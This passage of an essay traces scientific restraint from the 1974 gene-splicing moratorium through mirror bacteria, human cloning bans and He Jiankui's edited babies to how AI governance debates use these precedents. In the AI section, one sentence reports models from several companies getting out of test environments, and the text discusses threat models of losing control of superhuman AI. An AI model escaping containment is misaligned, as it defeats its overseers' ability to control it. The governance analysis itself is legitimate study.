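Time compared the moratorium with Leó Szilárd's attempt in 1939 to keep fission research secret, which failed when Frédéric Joliot refused to join. Berg had several advantages over Szilárd. Only a few laboratories could do the experiments in 1974, and many of their leaders had signed the letter. Most of these laboratories relied on public grants, so defying the Academy and the NIH would have been risky. Biologists also gained little from a secret result, and publishing it would have exposed the breach. These reasons to comply did not apply to Soviet weapons laboratories.

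Researchers also gave up little during the halt. It lasted about seven months, covered two types of experiment, and left them plenty of other work. No company lost sales, because there were no products yet. The conference's *Summary statement of the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA molecules* (1975) noted that the technique had no practical application yet. Two years later several groups were racing to clone the insulin gene, and one of them broke the rules. The patent application suggests that commercial pressure was already beginning when the scientists met.

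Later restraint in the same field was less successful. After biologists developed CRISPR, a cheap and precise tool for editing genes, scientists called for a halt to editing embryos that would become children. But in 2018 a Chinese researcher announced that babies had been born from embryos he had edited. Vermeer notes that other researchers had known about the project and had not stopped it. China later imprisoned the researcher for breaking its rules.

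### Mirror-image bacteria

In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning in *Science* about mirror bacteria, which do not yet exist. Many of the molecules of life come in two forms that mirror each other, like a pair of gloves. Natural proteins consist almost entirely of left-handed building blocks, and DNA of right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would reverse them all. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to detect it, and the viruses and predators that keep other bacteria in check might not attack it. Boing Boing's *Here's a great new thing to worry about* (2024) quotes the paper's worst case, "pervasive lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species".

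Like Berg, several of these scientists were warning against something they had hoped to do themselves. According to UNIAN's *"Дзеркальні бактерії" можуть наражати на небезпеку все життя на Землі*, they wrote that nobody should create mirror organisms without convincing evidence that the organisms would not be exceptionally dangerous, and that funders should refuse to support such work. They did not object to making individual mirror molecules, which can be useful as drugs because the body is slow to break them down.

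Mirror bacteria might prove weak. They would find fewer nutrients they could use, and the mismatch in shape that hides them from the immune system might also make it harder for them to attach to a host's cells. Researchers can test parts of the argument, for example by exposing immune cells to mirror proteins. But they cannot repeat the polyoma experiment with mirror bacteria, because they would first have to build the bacteria, which a laboratory might not be able to contain.

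In February 2025 scientists and others returned to Asilomar for a fiftieth-anniversary meeting called the Spirit of Asilomar, which Cobb (2025) discusses in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*. This time the programme included biological weapons, as well as synthetic cells and the possibility of mirror life.

Governments and international bodies have since begun to act. *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, a Straits Times article by the co-hosts of a September 2026 conference in Singapore, lists the main steps. In March 2026, scientific advisers to the UN Secretary-General called the risks "extraordinarily high" and recommended a global forum to work out rules. UNESCO's bioethics committee has called for a worldwide moratorium. In July, the United States barred federal funding for creating mirror organisms. No binding global ban exists, and limits on public funding do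 not cover privately funded work.

The scientists estimated in 2024 that a mirror bacterium was at least ten years away, but related research is advancing. In 2026 researchers at the University of Minnesota reported a synthetic cell, assembled from non-living chemicals, that could copy its own genome and divide for a few generations. It was neither a mirror cell nor fully alive. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has argued that a sufficiently powerful AI model could considerably shorten the time needed to create a mirror bacterium.

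Some of the conditions that helped in 1974 are present again. A mirror bacterium has no obvious commercial use. Nobody can build one yet, so scientists have given up almost nothing so far by holding back. But the methods that lead towards it also produce useful drugs and artificial cells, and scientists disagree about how early in this research a ban should begin. The ban would also have to last much longer than the seven-month moratorium of 1974.

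## Human cloning: bans before the first clone, 1997 to 2026

The moratorium on gene splicing lasted about seven months, while some bans on human cloning have lasted more than 25 years. Governments began writing them in 1997, after a Scottish laboratory announced that it had cloned a sheep, and there is still no verified human clone. It is hard to show that the bans prevented one, because cloning a person would also have been dangerous and it isn't clear how many people wanted to do it.

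### How cloning works

Dolly the sheep was born on 5 July 1996 at the Roslin Institute near Edinburgh. The team there used somatic cell nuclear transfer, which puts the nucleus of a body cell into an egg:

1. Researchers take an egg from a female and remove its nucleus, which holds nearly all of its DNA.
2. They take a cell from the animal they want to copy. Dolly's came from the udder of a six-year-old ewe.
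3. They join the cell or its nucleus to the emptied egg, usually with a pulse of electricity.
4. The egg resets the new nucleus. An udder cell carries all the sheep's genes, but many of them are switched off, and an embryo needs them to work again.
5. If the egg divides normally for several days, the researchers place the embryo in the womb of a surrogate mother.

The clone is in effect a much younger identical twin of the donor. Most attempts fail, often because the egg does not completely reset the nucleus, and the embryo dies early. The 277 attempts usually mentioned in accounts of Dolly are a count of eggs. According to Volný's *Dolly vznikla z buňky prsní žlázy dospělé ovce, což mělo být nemožné*, 277 eggs received a new nucleus at Roslin, 29 grew into embryos fit to transfer, and one became a lamb. Nearly all of the other 276 failed before there was a pregnancy, so they were not deformed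 sheep.

Cloning for research begins in the same way, but after five or six days the researchers break up the embryo and collect stem cells, which can grow into any tissue in the body. They hoped to grow tissue that a patient's immune system would accept because it carried the patient's own DNA. People who believe that human life begins with the embryo object to cloning for research at least as strongly as to cloning for birth, and their objection shaped nearly every attempt to write a law.

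### The reaction of 1997

Britain's *The Observer* broke the news in February 1997 that the Roslin Institute had cloned a sheep, Dolly, a few days before the paper was due in *Nature*. The institute received 3,000 telephone calls within a week. Some newspapers speculated about cloned celebrities and political leaders, according to tportal's *Prije 30 godina rođena je Dolly, ovca koja je zauvijek promijenila znanost*. The Stanford law professor Henry Greely (2020), in *Human reproductive cloning*, recalls talk of designer babies and armies of cloned slaves. Scientific American's *20 Years after Dolly the Sheep Led the Way* also mentions the hope that parents might get back children who had died. Much of this misunderstood the biology, since clones would begin life as babies and a clone of a dead child would be a different child.

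President Bill Clinton asked the National Bioethics Advisory Commission, an expert panel he had set up two years earlier, to review cloning. A week later he barred federal funding for human cloning and asked private laboratories to hold off. The New Atlantis' *The Threat of Human Cloning* (2015) calls the funding order largely symbolic, because Congress had already forbidden federal spending on creating human embryos for research. In Britain, the fertility regulator announced that cloning needed a licence and that it would not issue one for treatment, as *Using a moot to develop students’ understanding of human cloning* recounts.

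The commission reported after three months, and its advice was much calmer than the headlines. It concluded that trying to create a child by cloning was morally unacceptable "at this time" and recommended that Congress ban it. But it wanted the ban to lapse after three to five years so that the country could reconsider the question, and to be worded carefully so that it left other research alone. Congress never passed such a law, although an expiry date is a sensible response to the Collingridge dilemma because it lets legislators act early and correct themselves once they know more.

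### Whether the alarm was hysterical

The British bioethicist John Harris thought the reaction to Dolly was hysterical. He argued that officials who condemned cloning as an affront to human dignity rarely explained what they meant. Identical twins already share their genes, and nobody thinks this deprives either twin of dignity or individuality.

The philosopher Russell Blackford made a similar case in The Conversation in 2016. He wrote that people first responded to cloning with fear and disgust, and that governments passed draconian laws before dissenters had much chance to speak. He pointed out that many people once found in vitro fertilisation (IVF) abhorrent but accepted it when they saw the benefits. Both men would allow cloning if it were safe, but Blackford conceded that any clone born using the methods of 2016 would very probably have been seriously deformed.

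The Witherspoon Council, a group of American scholars and doctors, wrote the opposing case, which The New Atlantis published. One of its arguments is that the first cloned children would be the subjects of an experiment to find out whether cloning was safe, and could not consent to it. This is a good argument against trying now, but better results in animals would weaken it. Some risk would always remain, as it did for the first IVF baby.

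The council's other arguments would apply even to perfectly safe cloning:

- **Expectations:** parents would know how the clone's genetic twin had turned out, and might press the child to follow the same path or avoid it.
- **Kinship:** a woman who cloned herself would be raising her own twin, and the child could not have a genetic mother and father in the usual sense.
- **Manufacture:** choosing a child's whole genome in advance would make the child more like a product that parents order.

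Parents already press children to become musicians or take over the family firm, and the law does not stop those parents from having children. A clone might well feel the pressure more, but nobody has evidence of how much more. According to *The global governance of human cloning* (Langlois, 2017), most people on both sides of the debate agree that trying to clone a person would be wrong while it is so dangerous. They disagree mainly about whether a ban should continue once the danger has gone.

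Harris was right that the fears of duplicated people were hysterical, and the biology known in 1997 could have dispelled them. His argument is weaker if he also meant the ban itself, because the risk to the child was a good enough reason for one. Public alarm did show the volatility of a moral panic, in that it faded just as the technique came closer to working in people. In 1997 nobody had cloned a monkey from an adult, let alone a human embryo. When scientists in Oregon announced in 2013 that they had obtained stem cells from cloned human embryos, few newspapers ran editorials and politicians said almost nothing, a silence The New Atlantis complains about.

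### Treaties, declarations and national bans

The international rules came quickly, but few of them bind anyone.

| Year | Rule | What it opposes or prohibits | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | UNESCO declaration on the human genome | Cloning for birth | Not binding |
| 1998 | Council of Europe protocol | Creating a person genetically identical to another, living or dead | Binds countries that ratify it |
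| 2001 | UK Human Reproductive Cloning Act | Placing in a woman an embryo made by any means except fertilisation | Up to 10 years in prison |
| 2005 | UN Declaration on Human Cloning | All human cloning, with a qualification | Not binding |

By 2017 only 23 of the Council of Europe's 47 members had ratified the protocol. Britain had not, although its own law was strict. The Center for Public Integrity's *A human rights issue* (2004) describes how Britain punished cloning to produce a baby but allowed research on cloned embryos.

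The British Act came about partly through a campaign against cloning research. The Pro-Life Alliance, a group opposed to destroying embryos, asked the courts to declare that the country's 1990 law on embryos did not cover cloned ones. The law defined an embryo by fertilisation, which cloning does not involve. The High Court agreed in November 2001, which left cloning for birth outside the law, and Parliament banned it within three weeks. A higher court reversed the judgment soon afterwards. Parliament could act this quickly because nearly everyone opposed cloned babies and the new Act did not restrict research.

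At the United Nations, governments continued to debate cloning for birth and cloning for research together. France and Germany asked in 2001 for a binding treaty against cloning for birth. Some governments would not support such a treaty because they feared that banning only cloning for birth would imply approval of cloning for research. Others wanted to do that research and could not accept a ban that included it. Scientists mostly sided with the second group. The InterAcademy Panel, a network of national science academies, asked the UN to ban only cloning for birth, according to The Scientist's *Ban reproductive cloning, scientists urge UN*.

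After four years, the UN General Assembly gave up on a treaty and instead adopted a declaration on 8 March 2005, by 84 votes to 34 with 37 abstentions. It calls on countries to prohibit every form of human cloning to the extent that it conflicts with "human dignity and the protection of human life". A government that considers cloning for research compatible with human dignity can read that clause as permitting it. Britain, India and South Korea still voted against the declaration.

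In 2008, experts at UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, took up the idea of a treaty again and recommended one. They withdrew the recommendation in 2009 and revived it in 2010. Langlois, who attended some of the meetings, reports that the American delegation was baffled to find the idea "back on the table". Several developing countries wanted a treaty because they had no cloning laws of their own, but the effort ended in 2011 without a decision. Governments were more favourable in 2015, but no treaty followed.

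Every proposed federal ban in the United States failed because of the same dispute over embryos. Republicans generally wanted to outlaw all human cloning, while Democrats generally wanted to outlaw only the transfer of a cloned embryo to a womb. Opponents of the Democrats' approach called it "clone and kill" because it allowed people to create cloned embryos but not to let them be born. The House of Representatives passed a complete ban by 265 votes to 162 in July 2001 and passed it again in 2003, but the Senate did not vote on it either time. A narrower bill lost in the House in 2007, by 204 votes to 213. Most members of Congress would probably have voted to ban cloning babies if that had been the only question.

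Some American states ban human cloning, and in 1998 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) claimed authority over any attempt to clone a person. It said that researchers would need its permission and that it would refuse on safety grounds.

Nobody seems to keep an up-to-date count of national bans. In the early 2000s UNESCO counted fewer than 30 among 191 countries, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Dim chance for global cloning ban*. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Human Cloning Policies* puts the number at about 46, less than a quarter of all countries, but the page is undated and evidently old. Any total also depends on what counts as a ban. *Variations and voids*, a survey of cloning law, lists China as having no national legislation but ministerial regulations that prohibit cloning for birth. The number today is probably above 46, but many countries still have no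 law that mentions cloning.

### False claims and real embryos

In the years after Dolly, several people announced that they would clone a human being. Richard Seed, an American physicist, said in early 1998 that he would open a cloning clinic, but then apparently did nothing. Two fertility doctors, Severino Antinori and Panayiotis Zavos, promised a clone within two years. Each later claimed to have started pregnancies, but neither announced a birth.

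The Raëlians, a religious movement whose members believe that aliens created humanity, also tried to clone a human. They founded a company called Clonaid in 1997 and set up a laboratory in West Virginia. The FDA stopped the work there, and Clonaid moved to the Bahamas. In December 2002 it announced the birth of a cloned girl named Eve, and by 2004 it claimed to have produced 14 clones. It never allowed independent scientists to test any of the children, and hardly anyone believes the claims.

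Hwang Woo Suk, a respected South Korean scientist, did more damage. He reported in *Science* in 2004 that he had cloned human embryos and obtained stem cells from them. A year later he reported 11 more sets of stem cells from only 185 eggs. By December 2005 investigators had shown that he had fabricated the results. He had also paid for eggs and pressed women on his staff to provide them.

Genuine progress was slow. Shoukhrat Mitalipov's group in Oregon used more than 15,000 monkey eggs over about a decade before obtaining stem cells from cloned monkey embryos in 2007. One of its cloned monkey fetuses later developed a heartbeat but was miscarried after 81 days. In 2013 the group obtained stem cells from cloned human embryos, partly by adding caffeine to the fluid in which the eggs grew, and other laboratories soon repeated the work. Mitalipov did not try to start a pregnancy with any of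 the human embryos.

In January 2018 Qiang Sun, Zhen Liu and their colleagues in Shanghai announced the first monkeys cloned by the method used to make Dolly, two long-tailed macaques. Blackford had written less than two years earlier that attempts to clone monkeys kept failing. The team made the two macaques from the cells of a fetus. Two others cloned from the cells of adult monkeys died soon after birth.

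| | Dolly | Macaques from fetal cells | Macaques from adult cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eggs used | 277 | 127 | 290 |
| Embryos transferred | 29 | 79 | 181 |
| Surrogate mothers | 13 | 21 | 42 |
| Pregnancies | 1 | 6 | 22 |
| Live births | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Survived infancy | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The last column is most relevant to human cloning because the people who might want a clone want a copy of somebody already born. There, twenty-two pregnancies from adult cells produced two babies, and both died soon after birth.

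### Why nobody is known to have tried

Greely finds it odd that nobody has even announced a plan to clone a baby since the science started to work, and he invites readers to explain why. People made such announcements in 1998 and 2001, when nobody could yet clone a human embryo. By 2020 scientists had cloned human embryos and monkeys, many countries still had no ban, and there were more billionaires than ever who might want to clone themselves.

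The law can be only part of the answer. Greely notes that it had changed little in two decades, so it cannot easily explain why the announcements stopped. When the FDA closed Clonaid's laboratory in West Virginia, the company went elsewhere, and lack of skill probably stopped it in the Bahamas. The law may do more to deter competent people. A good fertility doctor could lose their licence, and a ban at home makes it harder to recruit patients or publish results even if the work takes place abroad.

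Danger to the child better explains why skilled scientists hold back. Pearls and Irritations' *Thirty years after Dolly, cloning is not what we expected* (July 2026) names safety as the main barrier. A longer version of the article, *30 years since Dolly the sheep was born* (Dushyanthen, 2026), traces cloning's high failure rate to incomplete resetting of the nucleus. The developmental biologist Rolf Zeller told the Swiss broadcaster SRF that many cloned animals are malformed or die young, and cited Dolly's tumours and arthritis (*Klonen ist 30 Jahre nach Dolly alltäglich*, 2026). Dolly is a doubtful example, because a common sheep virus probably caused her lung tumours, and four sheep cloned from the same line of cells were healthy in old age. The worst losses come during pregnancy and just after birth.

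If human cells behaved like those of the adult macaques, a would-be cloner would need about 290 eggs and 42 surrogate mothers. A donor typically provides around a dozen eggs at a time, so the project would take roughly 24 donations. At about $5,000 each, the fee that The New Atlantis gives, the eggs would cost $120,000, and the surrogates might cost another $4 million. A billionaire could easily afford this, but the project would also need the cooperation of more than sixty women. On the macaque figures, it would result in twenty miscarriages or stillbirths and two infant deaths. A cloner would struggle to recruit a competent team and would find it even harder to keep the project secret.

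Danger doesn't fully explain Greely's puzzle, though. Cloning was no safer in 2001, yet Antinori and Zavos still promised it. The difference by 2020 was probably that promising or announcing a clone no longer drew much attention. Clonaid's unproven claims of cloned babies and Hwang's fraud had taught journalists to ask for evidence, and Greely says that people stopped listening to Zavos.

Demand for human clones also seems weak, though not zero. Most infertile couples can use IVF or donated eggs and sperm. Greely would like to think people have learned that a clone is a different person from the original, but he doubts it. The market for cloned pets supports his doubt. According to SRF, American owners pay $20,000 to $50,000 to clone a dog or cat, and the companies promise that the animal will come back. Bereaved parents might want cloning for the same reason, but no clinic is known to have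 offered it to them since the early claims collapsed.

Better alternatives removed the scientific reason to clone human embryos. In 2006 Shinya Yamanaka of Kyoto University turned ordinary mouse cells into something very like embryonic stem cells by adding a few genes, and he and others did the same with human cells the next year. The method needs no eggs and destroys no embryos. Ian Wilmut, who had led the team that made Dolly, switched to it in 2008. Japan has approved the first two treatments based on such cells, for heart failure and Parkinson's disease, according to Ara Balears' *Thirty years of Dolly*. The Roslin Institute no longer clones animals (University of Edinburgh's *Celebrating Dolly the Sheep’s legacy, 25 years on*). These changes don't help anyone who wants a cloned baby, but they mean that few laboratories practise the skills needed to make one.

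Greely has since leaned towards such explanations. In Live Science's *Why haven't we cloned a human yet?*, he says that there is no good reason to make human clones, that reprogrammed cells have replaced cloned embryos for medical purposes, and that public interest has moved to gene editing.

Professional norms are the hardest of these causes to separate from the rest. Scientists who clone embryos overwhelmingly condemn cloning for birth, and Mitalipov's restraint is consistent with that. But the norm is easy to obey while cloning for birth would probably fail, harm a child and end the scientist's career. It would be properly tested only if cloning became about as safe as IVF.

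The bans may have discouraged a few clinics and kept research money away, which would have slowed the technique's improvement. But so far there is no good evidence that they prevented the birth of a clone that would otherwise have lived. The fear that cloning would injure children was accurate, and the difficulty that made cloning dangerous was also the main reason people didn't try it. The absence of known attempts doesn't prove that there were none, since anyone whose secret attempts all miscarried would have good reason to keep quiet.

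### The gene-edited babies of 2018

A similar prohibition failed in human embryo editing. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui revealed that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited with CRISPR, and a third child followed some months later. He had tried to disable a gene that HIV uses to enter cells. At the end of 2019 a court sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally.

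Gene editing of human embryos is an unusually close comparison with cloning, because the Chinese health ministry's 2003 rules on fertility treatment prohibited both. Doctors and scientists faced the same ministry and much the same penalties for either, yet somebody broke the rule on gene editing and nobody is known to have broken the rule on cloning. The wording and strength of the rules therefore cannot explain the difference.

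Editing embryos was much easier to attempt than cloning. A fertility clinic can already produce embryos that are likely to become healthy babies, and the editor adds an injection at the start. He Jiankui needed a handful of couples rather than the dozens of surrogates that cloning would require. He could offer the couples fertility treatment, which was hard to get in China because the men had HIV, and the prospect of children whom the virus could not infect. The medical case was poor, because doctors could already prevent a father from passing on HIV by washing his sperm, but no would-be cloner could easily have given couples a similar motive. He Jiankui also seems to have expected fame. Greely compares him to ambitious young scientists who hope to be hailed eventually as modern Galileos.

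China responded by amending its criminal code, which since March 2021 has made implanting an edited or cloned human embryo a crime punishable by up to seven years in prison. In the United States, Congress has forbidden the FDA since 2015 to consider applications to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. This ban is a clause in the annual spending law, so it lapses unless Congress renews it.

Investors have begun to fund research on editing human embryos. In 2025 at least two American start-ups, Preventive and Manhattan Genomics, announced that they would work on editing embryos to prevent inherited disease. Preventive raised about $30 million. Both companies said they would begin with laboratory studies of whether editing could be made safe. Cloning for birth never attracted comparable investors, even when its promoters were appearing on television. Couples who carry a serious genetic disease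 are more plausible customers for embryo editing, although most of them can already avoid passing the disease on by having a clinic test their embryos and choose an unaffected one.

Embryo editing could also give human cloning a purpose it has lacked. Editing an embryo directly is risky because the change may miss some cells or damage other genes, and nobody can check every cell without destroying the embryo. Researchers who make genetically altered pigs often avoid this problem by editing cells in a dish, picking one where the change worked, and cloning it. Harvard geneticist George Church told Live Science that editing through cloning is typically more precise than editing the body cells of somebody already born, and that it can alter more genes. If somebody made the method safe for humans, a company that wanted to make many changes to an embryo would have a reason to use it.

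Some existing bans might not clearly cover that use. The Council of Europe's protocol prohibits creating a person genetically identical to another, and a lawyer could argue that an edited clone is no longer identical. Britain's rule would be harder to get around because it depends on how the embryo was made.

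## What the AI debate takes from these cases, 2014 to 2026

Opposing sides in the AI debate often cite the same history. Some present human cloning as a scare that came to nothing, others as proof that a ban can hold. Such comparisons began well before chatbots. In August 2014 Elon Musk wrote on Twitter that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. By September 2026 the heads of several AI companies and the director of the CIA had also compared AI to nuclear technology, according to an essay in *Foreign Affairs* that Minval republished in Russian.

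Writers take four main ideas from the past cases: that alarm about new technology is usually mistaken, that people learn to manage real risks, that governments can halt a technology if they want to, and that nuclear institutions are a model for governing AI. The policies based on these ideas range from leaving AI alone to banning its most advanced forms.

### Alarm as a recurring mistake

Writing for the Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank, Grady and Castro divide their "tech panic cycle" into four stages. At first few people know about a technology, so fears stay low. Then campaigners, threatened industries, journalists and politicians repeat each other's warnings, and fear rises to a peak. It falls as the public starts using the technology and finds it helpful. Finally people move on, and the campaigners turn to something newer. In May 2023 Grady and Castro placed generative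 AI in the stage of rising fear and expected the hysteria to get worse before it faded.

Much of their evidence comes from old newspapers. The American press of the 1920s blamed jazz for suicides and murder, and a physician at Heidelberg blamed the jazz age for tooth decay. The Pessimists Archive, a website that Louis Anslow curates, collects similar cuttings about bicycles, radio and other things that were once new. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI, relied on the archive in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023). He argued that every technology that matters, from electric lighting to the internet, has set off a moral panic, though he granted that a panic can start from a legitimate concern.

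If Andreessen is right that every important technology causes alarm, then alarm is not evidence for or against danger. Suppose that 100 important technologies appear, that five of them are truly dangerous, and that people panic about all 100. Someone who hears of a panic about one of them should still put the chance of danger at 5 in 100, the same as without the panic. So the argument is a fair reason to disregard alarm, but it doesn't show that AI is safe. To show that, Andreessen needs a separate claim that the history of past panics can't settle, namely that AI is only code that people write and control, and that expecting it to decide to kill humanity is a "category error".

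The cycle is also hard to test because its stages have no fixed length, so it can fit almost any record. In Grady and Castro's account, the panic over printed books begins with a fifteenth-century abbot who defended copying by hand and fades only in the twentieth century. If they meant that fear of AI would fade within a few years, events so far don't support their forecast. The *Foreign Affairs* essay reports alarm in Washington after OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed that their models had got out of test environments.

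One of their cases is less one-sided than they suggest. They call musicians' fear of losing work to recordings unfounded because live music survived. But when sound films arrived in the late 1920s, thousands of American musicians who had accompanied silent films lost their jobs. In 1942 the musicians' union stopped its members from making records, and it lifted the ban only in return for royalties. Like the handloom weavers, the musicians were right to fear for their own work, although they were wrong about the economy as a whole.

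Grady and Castro also concede that some past fears came to nothing because "society and markets often adapted to mitigate risks". Cases where that happened are examples for the argument that advanced AI will be contained because earlier risks were.

### Checking 88 supposed false alarms

People collect old cuttings about jazz because the alarm in them looks foolish now, so a collection of them cannot show how often alarm is mistaken. Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner studied mistaken alarm more systematically in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a 2013 chapter for the European Environment Agency. They looked for what they called regulatory false positives, cases in which a government acted against a risk that turned out to be minor or nonexistent. They searched the science policy literature for cases that had been described this way, drew on interviews with regulation specialists,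 and compared each of the resulting 88 cases with the current evidence.

Only four of the 88 held up as false alarms:

- the swine flu epidemic that American officials expected in 1976
- the artificial sweetener saccharin, which causes bladder cancer in rats by a process that does not seem to occur in people
- food irradiation, as a danger to consumers
- southern corn leaf blight, a crop disease

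In many of the other cases, the risk was real or scientists had not yet settled the question. In some, governments had never regulated the supposed danger, or had reduced one risk by increasing another. The swine flu case shows that false alarms can themselves do harm. The United States vaccinated more than 40 million people against an epidemic that never came, and several hundred of them developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis.

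Four out of 88 is less than 5 per cent, but this is not the share of all alarms that prove false. Hansen and Tickner started with cases that critics of regulation had picked out, mostly about health and the environment. They counted only alarms that led to government action, which left out jazz and most other scares in the Pessimists Archive. Some cases still open in 2013 may also turn out to be false alarms. Their review does show that lists of false alarms are often wrong.

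Such lists also leave out the warnings that people wrongly dismissed. In 1898 Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported that asbestos dust was harming workers. Britain first regulated the dust in 1931 and banned the last type of asbestos in 1999. After several American workers died making the lead additive for petrol in 1924, the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson warned that exhaust fumes from leaded petrol would slowly poison the public, and that the fuel would be in almost universal use before people noticed. In 1926 a government committee found no good grounds for a ban, and the United States did not finish removing lead from petrol for cars until 1996.

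Unlike the newspapers that blamed jazz for murder, Deane and Henderson were specialists describing a specific way people would be harmed. Who gives a warning, and how precisely, seem better guides to whether to take it seriously than how loud the alarm is. Warnings about AI come from both kinds of people, so past panics are a poor reason to dismiss them all.

### Real risks that people learn to manage

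Bill Gates's 2023 post, with its example of car safety, is probably still the clearest statement of the view that AI's risks are real but manageable. He discussed risks including faked videos, cyberattacks, lost jobs, biased decisions and students who let AI do their writing, and for each he suggested a remedy or recalled an earlier problem that people had solved. For example, teachers once worried that pocket calculators would stop children from learning arithmetic, and then found ways to teach with them.

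This is a sensible way to think about those risks, but Gates left out the one that most worries people who want AI stopped. He wrote that he was not dealing with an AI that could learn any subject or task. He asked what would happen if such a system set goals that conflicted with humanity's, but did not try to answer. People who quote the post as reassurance about that danger are applying it to a question Gates set aside.

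His argument was weakest when he turned from cars to nuclear weapons. He credited the non-proliferation system, despite its faults, with preventing the all-out nuclear war his generation had feared, and suggested that governments consider a similar body for AI. But the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) did little to stop the United States and the Soviet Union from using the bombs they had, and the false alarms of 1979 and 1983 happened while it was in force.

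The main reply to Gates is that the first serious AI failure, unlike a car crash, might be too large to learn from. The history of inventions is little help in judging how bad that failure would be.

### Past restraint as a precedent for halting AI

Other writers use the same history to argue that people can stop a technology. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace of AI Impacts disputed the common belief that nobody can hold back something so useful. She listed technologies that people had slowed or given up despite their apparent value, including nuclear power, human cloning and some medical research. American regulators, for example, barred human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year, for roughly three decades.

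The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who helped found the Future of Life Institute, argues at greater length from the same premise. In *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future*, Aguirre (2024) expects AI to outperform human experts, perhaps within a few years, and thinks people are likely to lose control of it. He believes weaker systems could provide nearly all the benefits people want. He therefore proposes fixed limits on the computation used to train any single AI model and on how fast the model may run. To show that a halt is possible, he cites human cloning, the editing of inheritable genes, eugenics and advanced biological weapons as things humanity chose not to develop or stopped developing.

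Those four cases vary a good deal:

| Case | What happened |
|---|---|
| Human cloning | No known breach, but little demand and a high risk to the child |
| Editing inheritable genes | He Jiankui broke the rules in 2018 |
| Eugenics | American states sterilised more than 60,000 people before the practice ended |
| Biological weapons | The Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme after signing the treaty against them |

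The list is quite good evidence that societies can turn against a technology and mostly stay away from it, but much weaker evidence that they can stop everyone. The rules on gene editing failed to prevent He Jiankui's experiment, but they could still protect other children afterward. If Aguirre is right about superhuman AI, a single failure might cause the disaster that his limit is meant to prevent.

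Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use more ordinary examples in *Can a technology really be stopped?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They point out that the United States strictly regulates drugs, housing and reactors, and that every state requires hairdressers to pass a licensing exam. They think many such rules go too far, and suspect that the American drug regulator causes more deaths than it prevents. They argue that societies that can hold back useful and fairly safe things can also hold back something that would kill everyone. They want a narrow ban that would let people keep today's chatbots but stop anyone from using large numbers of specialised chips to develop more capable AI.

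A ban on superhuman AI would have to hold in every country able to build it, as Yudkowsky and Soares recognise. The United States can enforce a licence for hairdressers on its own, but when its rules helped make nuclear reactors too expensive, China kept building them. The best precedents for an AI ban are therefore international agreements such as the treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, which have a mixed record.

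The main objection is that AI is worth far more than anything people have given up so far. Grace, Yudkowsky and Soares answer that its value is an illusion if it kills the people who build it. The winner of an ordinary arms race gains something, but here there might be no winner. How much this argument changes governments' choices depends on what they believe. Suppose, for illustration, that two governments each value a world where nobody builds superhuman AI at 50, winning the race at 100, losing it at 10 and human extinction at 0. If both build, each has an even chance of winning. The table gives the average result of each choice.

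| Government's belief and choice | Rival holds off | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of extinction if anyone builds: hold off | 50 | 9 |
| 10% chance of extinction if anyone builds: build | 90 | 50 |
| 60% chance of extinction if anyone builds: hold off | 50 | 4 |
| 60% chance of extinction if anyone builds: build | 40 | 22 |

At a 10 per cent chance of extinction, building is the better choice whatever the rival does. At 60 per cent, holding off is better only if the government expects its rival to hold off too, so even two frightened governments might race because neither trusts the other. Building loses all its appeal only when extinction is certain, which is close to what Yudkowsky and Soares believe. They say the real obstacle is that most people have not understood the threat, but on these numbers governments would also need some way to check on each other.

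### Nuclear institutions as a model

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) helps governments check on each other, so it appeals to people who want international rules for AI. In May 2023 Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI proposed something like it in *Governance of superintelligence*. An international authority would oversee any project above a certain level of capability or computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits, test whether systems met safety standards and restrict their use. It would deal only with threats to human survival, and individual countries would decide questions such as what a chatbot may say. The three opposed a halt to development because they thought it would take something like global surveillance and might still fail.

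The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, has also proposed an AI equivalent of the IAEA. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has cited the agency as an example. His colleague Haydn Belfield has suggested an NPT-like scheme that would let only countries with good enough domestic rules own powerful chips.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes a form of deterrence called "mutual assured AI malfunction", modelled on the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If one country tried to gain sole control of superhuman AI, its rivals could sabotage the attempt by cyberattack or, at the extreme, by bombing data centres. The threat is meant to deter any country from trying. In Townhall's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Taught Us How to Control Existential Technology* (2026), a former American nuclear war planner also wants sabotage of another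 country's reckless project to be "a credible risk".

The comparison with nuclear deterrence is looser than the name suggests. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation for an attack that everybody would notice. Under the proposal of Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, a government would have to strike first, on incomplete information, before its rival finished an AI project that outsiders could not easily see. A closer precedent is Israel's bombing of an Iraqi reactor in 1981, which the *Foreign Affairs* essay counts among the air strikes that destroyed nuclear programmes. But the bombing destroyed only the reactor. Iraq then pursued a bomb in secret until the 1991 war, and the strike may have made its programme harder to find.

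### What 43 studies take from the nuclear case

Sophia Hatz, a political scientist at Uppsala University, has reviewed research that applies nuclear history to AI. She searched two academic databases, a preprint archive and the web for English-language work, then followed up the references. She included studies that were mainly about the risks or governance of AI and explicitly used the nuclear case. She excluded any that discussed the analogy without examining a nuclear case or theory, made no recommendations, or only proposed extending existing agreements to particular uses of AI. That left 43 studies, which she sorted by the problem they address.

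| Problem | Nuclear material | Example of a lesson for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Early development | Secrecy, spies and the failed plans of the 1940s | Rivals will reject a plan that locks in one country's lead |
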